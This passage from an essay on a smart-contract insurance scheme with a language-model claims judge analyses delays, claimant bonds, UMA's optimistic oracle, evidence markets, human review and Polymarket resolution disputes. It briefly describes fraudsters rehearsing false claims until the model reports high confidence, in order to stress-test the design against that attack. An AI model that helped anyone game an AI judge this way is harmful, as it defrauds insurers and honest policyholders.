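Somebody also needs the power to stop payments, but they could use it to freeze money owed to honest people. The contract could require several people to agree to a pause, and end the pause automatically after a week unless they renew it.

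A delay between the verdict and the payment gives people time to catch a mistake while the money is still in the contract. With a three-day delay, a thief who signs PAY for 100 claims gets nothing until the fourth day. However, the delay only helps if someone checks the claims, and a claimant with a flooded kitchen may need the money immediately.

The contract could pay $500 immediately and the rest after three days. If the insurer always caught false claims during the delay, an attacker who spent $20 per attempt and had a 1% success rate would lose $15 per attempt on average (0.01 × $500 − $20 = −$15).

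### What a bond does to the attacker's profit

None of these measures charges the attacker for a failed claim. Suppose every claimant has to deposit a bond, *B*, and loses it if the claim fails. The attacker's expected profit becomes

*pG* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*B*.

With a $100 bond and the earlier figures, this is

0.01 × $5,000 − $20 − 0.99 × $100 = −$69.

The attacker used to make an average of $30 per attempt and now loses $69. The attack becomes profitable again when *p* exceeds

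(*c* + *B*)/(*G* + *B*) = $120/$5,100 = 2.35%.

The bond also reduces the advantage of automation. If software cuts the cost of a false claim from $20 to $2, the break-even rate falls only from 2.35% to 2%, because software doesn't reduce the bond. Without a bond, the rate would fall by a factor of ten.

Bonds work less well against attackers who rehearse:

| Attacker's success rate | Average profit without a bond | Average profit with a $100 bond | Bond at which the attacker breaks even |
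|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 | −$69 | $30 |
| 5% | $230 | $135 | $242 |
| 10% | $480 | $390 | $533 |
| 50% | $2,480 | $2,430 | $4,960 |

A $100 bond would barely deter an attacker who raises the success rate to 50% by testing claims privately. The bond that would stop this attacker is almost as large as the payment, and few people could afford it just after a pipe burst.

Even a $100 bond burdens honest claimants. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of honest claims, ten out of 200 honest claimants each lose $100 on top of the $5,000 they were owed, so a successful appeal should return the bond. Some people who are already paying a plumber won't be able to spare the $100 and may not claim at all.

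If the insurer keeps the lost bonds, it earns money from every rejection and has less reason to fix a model that is too strict. The contract could instead put the bonds in a fund that pays for independent reviews.

### How an optimistic oracle works

On Polymarket, anyone who proposes an answer to UMA's optimistic oracle must deposit a $750 bond, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. If nobody disputes the answer within a set window, usually a few hours, it stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a $2 reward.

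Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can dispute it by putting up a bond of their own. UMA allows only one dispute per proposal, and the holders of its token settle it by vote. They submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24, so nobody can copy an earlier vote. The losing side forfeits its bond, and if the proposer loses, part of that bond goes to the disputer.

This design makes careless proposers lose money. If every wrong answer were successfully disputed, a proposer would gain $2 for each correct answer and lose $750 for each wrong one. It would need to be right more than 99.73% of the time to make money. A company that proposed a language model's answers with 95% accuracy would lose an average of $35.60 per proposal, so it would have to avoid proposing answers when the model's confidence was low.

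A wrong answer stands if nobody disputes it. UMA argues that disputes are rare because the bond discourages false statements and rewards people for finding them. But disputes could also be rare because few people check.

On Polymarket, traders who would lose money if the model is wrong have a strong reason to check its answer. Fewer people have such a reason with the insurance contract. Suppose reading a claim takes $10 worth of someone's time, and an outsider who catches a false one earns half the claimant's $100 bond. Checking is worthwhile for the outsider only if more than one in five approved claims is false. The insurer loses $5,000 on each false claim, so checking is worthwhile for it if more than one in 500 is false.

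The insurer would probably do most of the checking, which would make the contract more dependent on one company. It could also dispute valid claims to delay payment, unless it risked a bond each time. Outsiders can check a claim only if they can read it, so an honest claimant might have to publish photographs of their home.

OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a version of UMA's oracle in which an authorised party has to settle the request even after the window closes without a dispute. That party could add a useful last check, but could also hold up a correct answer.

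### Evidence markets

A language model can also judge first, with people reviewing its decision only when somebody objects. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose a prediction market where traders submit evidence as well as bets. A leading language model checks each piece of evidence by default. Traders who disagree with the model can stake money on a dispute, and whoever decides the dispute sees the full history.

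The proposed market is for questions that no future event will settle. The main example is which of several AI models is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and the market closes after collecting a set number of them.

The evidence then sets the odds of each outcome, and the market draws one at random. If a share *θ*₁ of the evidence supports one outcome and *θ*₂ supports the other, the first wins with probability

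e^(*θ*₁/*τ*) / (e^(*θ*₁/*τ*) + e^(*θ*₂/*τ*)),

where *τ* controls how random the draw is. Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and 60 out of 100 pieces of evidence support the first outcome. It wins with a probability of 88%. If one more piece supported it instead of the other, the probability would rise to 90%. The random draw makes it hard for a trader to change the result by withholding a few pieces of evidence.

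Hossain and colleagues prove that traders have almost nothing to gain by hiding evidence or misreporting their beliefs. However, the proof assumes that traders can choose which evidence to submit but can't fabricate it. The model and the staked disputes have to detect fabrication, so the proof wouldn't protect an insurer from a forged invoice.

The random draw would also be hard to justify to a policyholder. A claim may have only one repair report, and few people would accept a 12% chance of losing a claim that most of the evidence supports. The staked disputes are easier to adopt. The model decides most claims, and people judge only those that somebody will risk money to dispute.

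### Sending uncertain claims to a person

The insurer can also have the model refer claims to people when it is unsure. Kota's three models were right almost 98% of the time when they agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions. If a panel of models performed the same way on 200 insurance claims, it would decide 94 automatically and get about two wrong. People would review the other 106, which would take about 23 hours at 13 minutes each, the time Bosse and colleagues' expert needed per question.

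Referring uncertain claims to people catches an error only if the model reports low confidence, and a fraudster can test versions of a claim until the model reports high confidence. The insurer should therefore also have them review a random sample of approved claims.

Suppose reviewers check one approved claim in five before payment and spot every false one. An attacker's 50% success rate would fall to 40%, and the average profit with a $100 bond would still be $1,920. The larger benefit is early warning. If the model approves ten false claims, reviewers have an 89% chance of catching at least one. The insurer can then pause payments and look for similar claims before it has paid out much under the daily cap.

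Attackers might try to overwhelm the reviewers with doubtful claims. Reviewing a thousand of them would take about 217 hours of work, but the attacker would lose $100,000 in bonds if the reviewers rejected them all.

Honest claimants have to wait for a reviewer and show a stranger their file. The reviewers also gain the power that the contract was meant to take away from individuals. They can accept bribes or favour the insurer that pays them.

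### When people settle the dispute

UMA's voters have decided disputes over far more money than any known insurance contract holds, so their record gives some idea of how well people work as a last resort.

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that people had traded $242 million on the disputed market about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's suit, while all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million. A large enough bet could therefore make it profitable to buy votes. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because trading volume counts the same shares each time they change hands. But the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, so an attacker might need to persuade only a few people.

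The Iran market of June 2026 was even larger. Traders bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by certain dates. The two countries announced a memorandum of understanding just before the 15 June deadline. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that supporters of "Yes" cited statements from Donald Trump and Iran's Supreme National Security Council as proof that both governments had confirmed the deal in time.

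Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* gives the case for "No". The memorandum declared a permanent end to military operations, but also committed the two countries to reach a final agreement within 60 days. Trump formally signed it on 17 June, two days after the market's 15 June deadline. UMA's voters nevertheless chose "Yes". By then, trading across all the dates had grown from $345 million to about $479 million, including $177 million on the 15 June deadline.

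A trader who lost about $2,300 calculated that seven of the 565 voters cast 50.3% of the votes, all for "Yes". Ynetnews concludes that these seven people effectively decided the outcome. They had enough votes to do so, but "Yes" would probably have won easily without them. The Block reported during the vote that over 99% of the voting power supported "Yes". If the final count was similar, nearly all the other votes were also for "Yes".

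This near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the majority, which gives each voter a reason to vote as they expect others to. The same trader also linked at least three cryptocurrency wallets that had bet on "Yes" to votes for "Yes". 杨 adds in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a Chinese news report, that trading continued during the dispute. So a voter could buy more shares in an outcome before helping to decide it.

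Some of the losing traders threatened to sue. Polymarket did not respond to Ynetnews. CoinDesk (2025) reported that in an earlier dispute over a Ukraine market, Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected and that the market had settled too soon, but still refused refunds, saying that this wasn't a "market failure".

Two traders sued Polymarket in New York on 3 July 2026 over a different market, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices. They had bet that Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell some by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May but disclosed the sale only after the deadline. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports their claim that Polymarket then added a clarification that effectively required public confirmation by the deadline. UMA's voters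 settled the market as "No". The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* found no public response from Polymarket at the time, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

An insurer could avoid some of these problems by having the contract store the policy's wording when a customer buys it, so that later clarifications apply only to new policies. The contract could also bar anyone with money in the pool from judging claims, although anonymous voters could evade that rule by using another wallet. Named, independent adjusters would be easier to hold responsible, but policyholders would have to trust whoever appointed them.

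The two traders in New York at least have a company to sue. If nobody took legal responsibility for the insurance contract, a claimant whom the adjusters wrongly rejected might have no one to sue.
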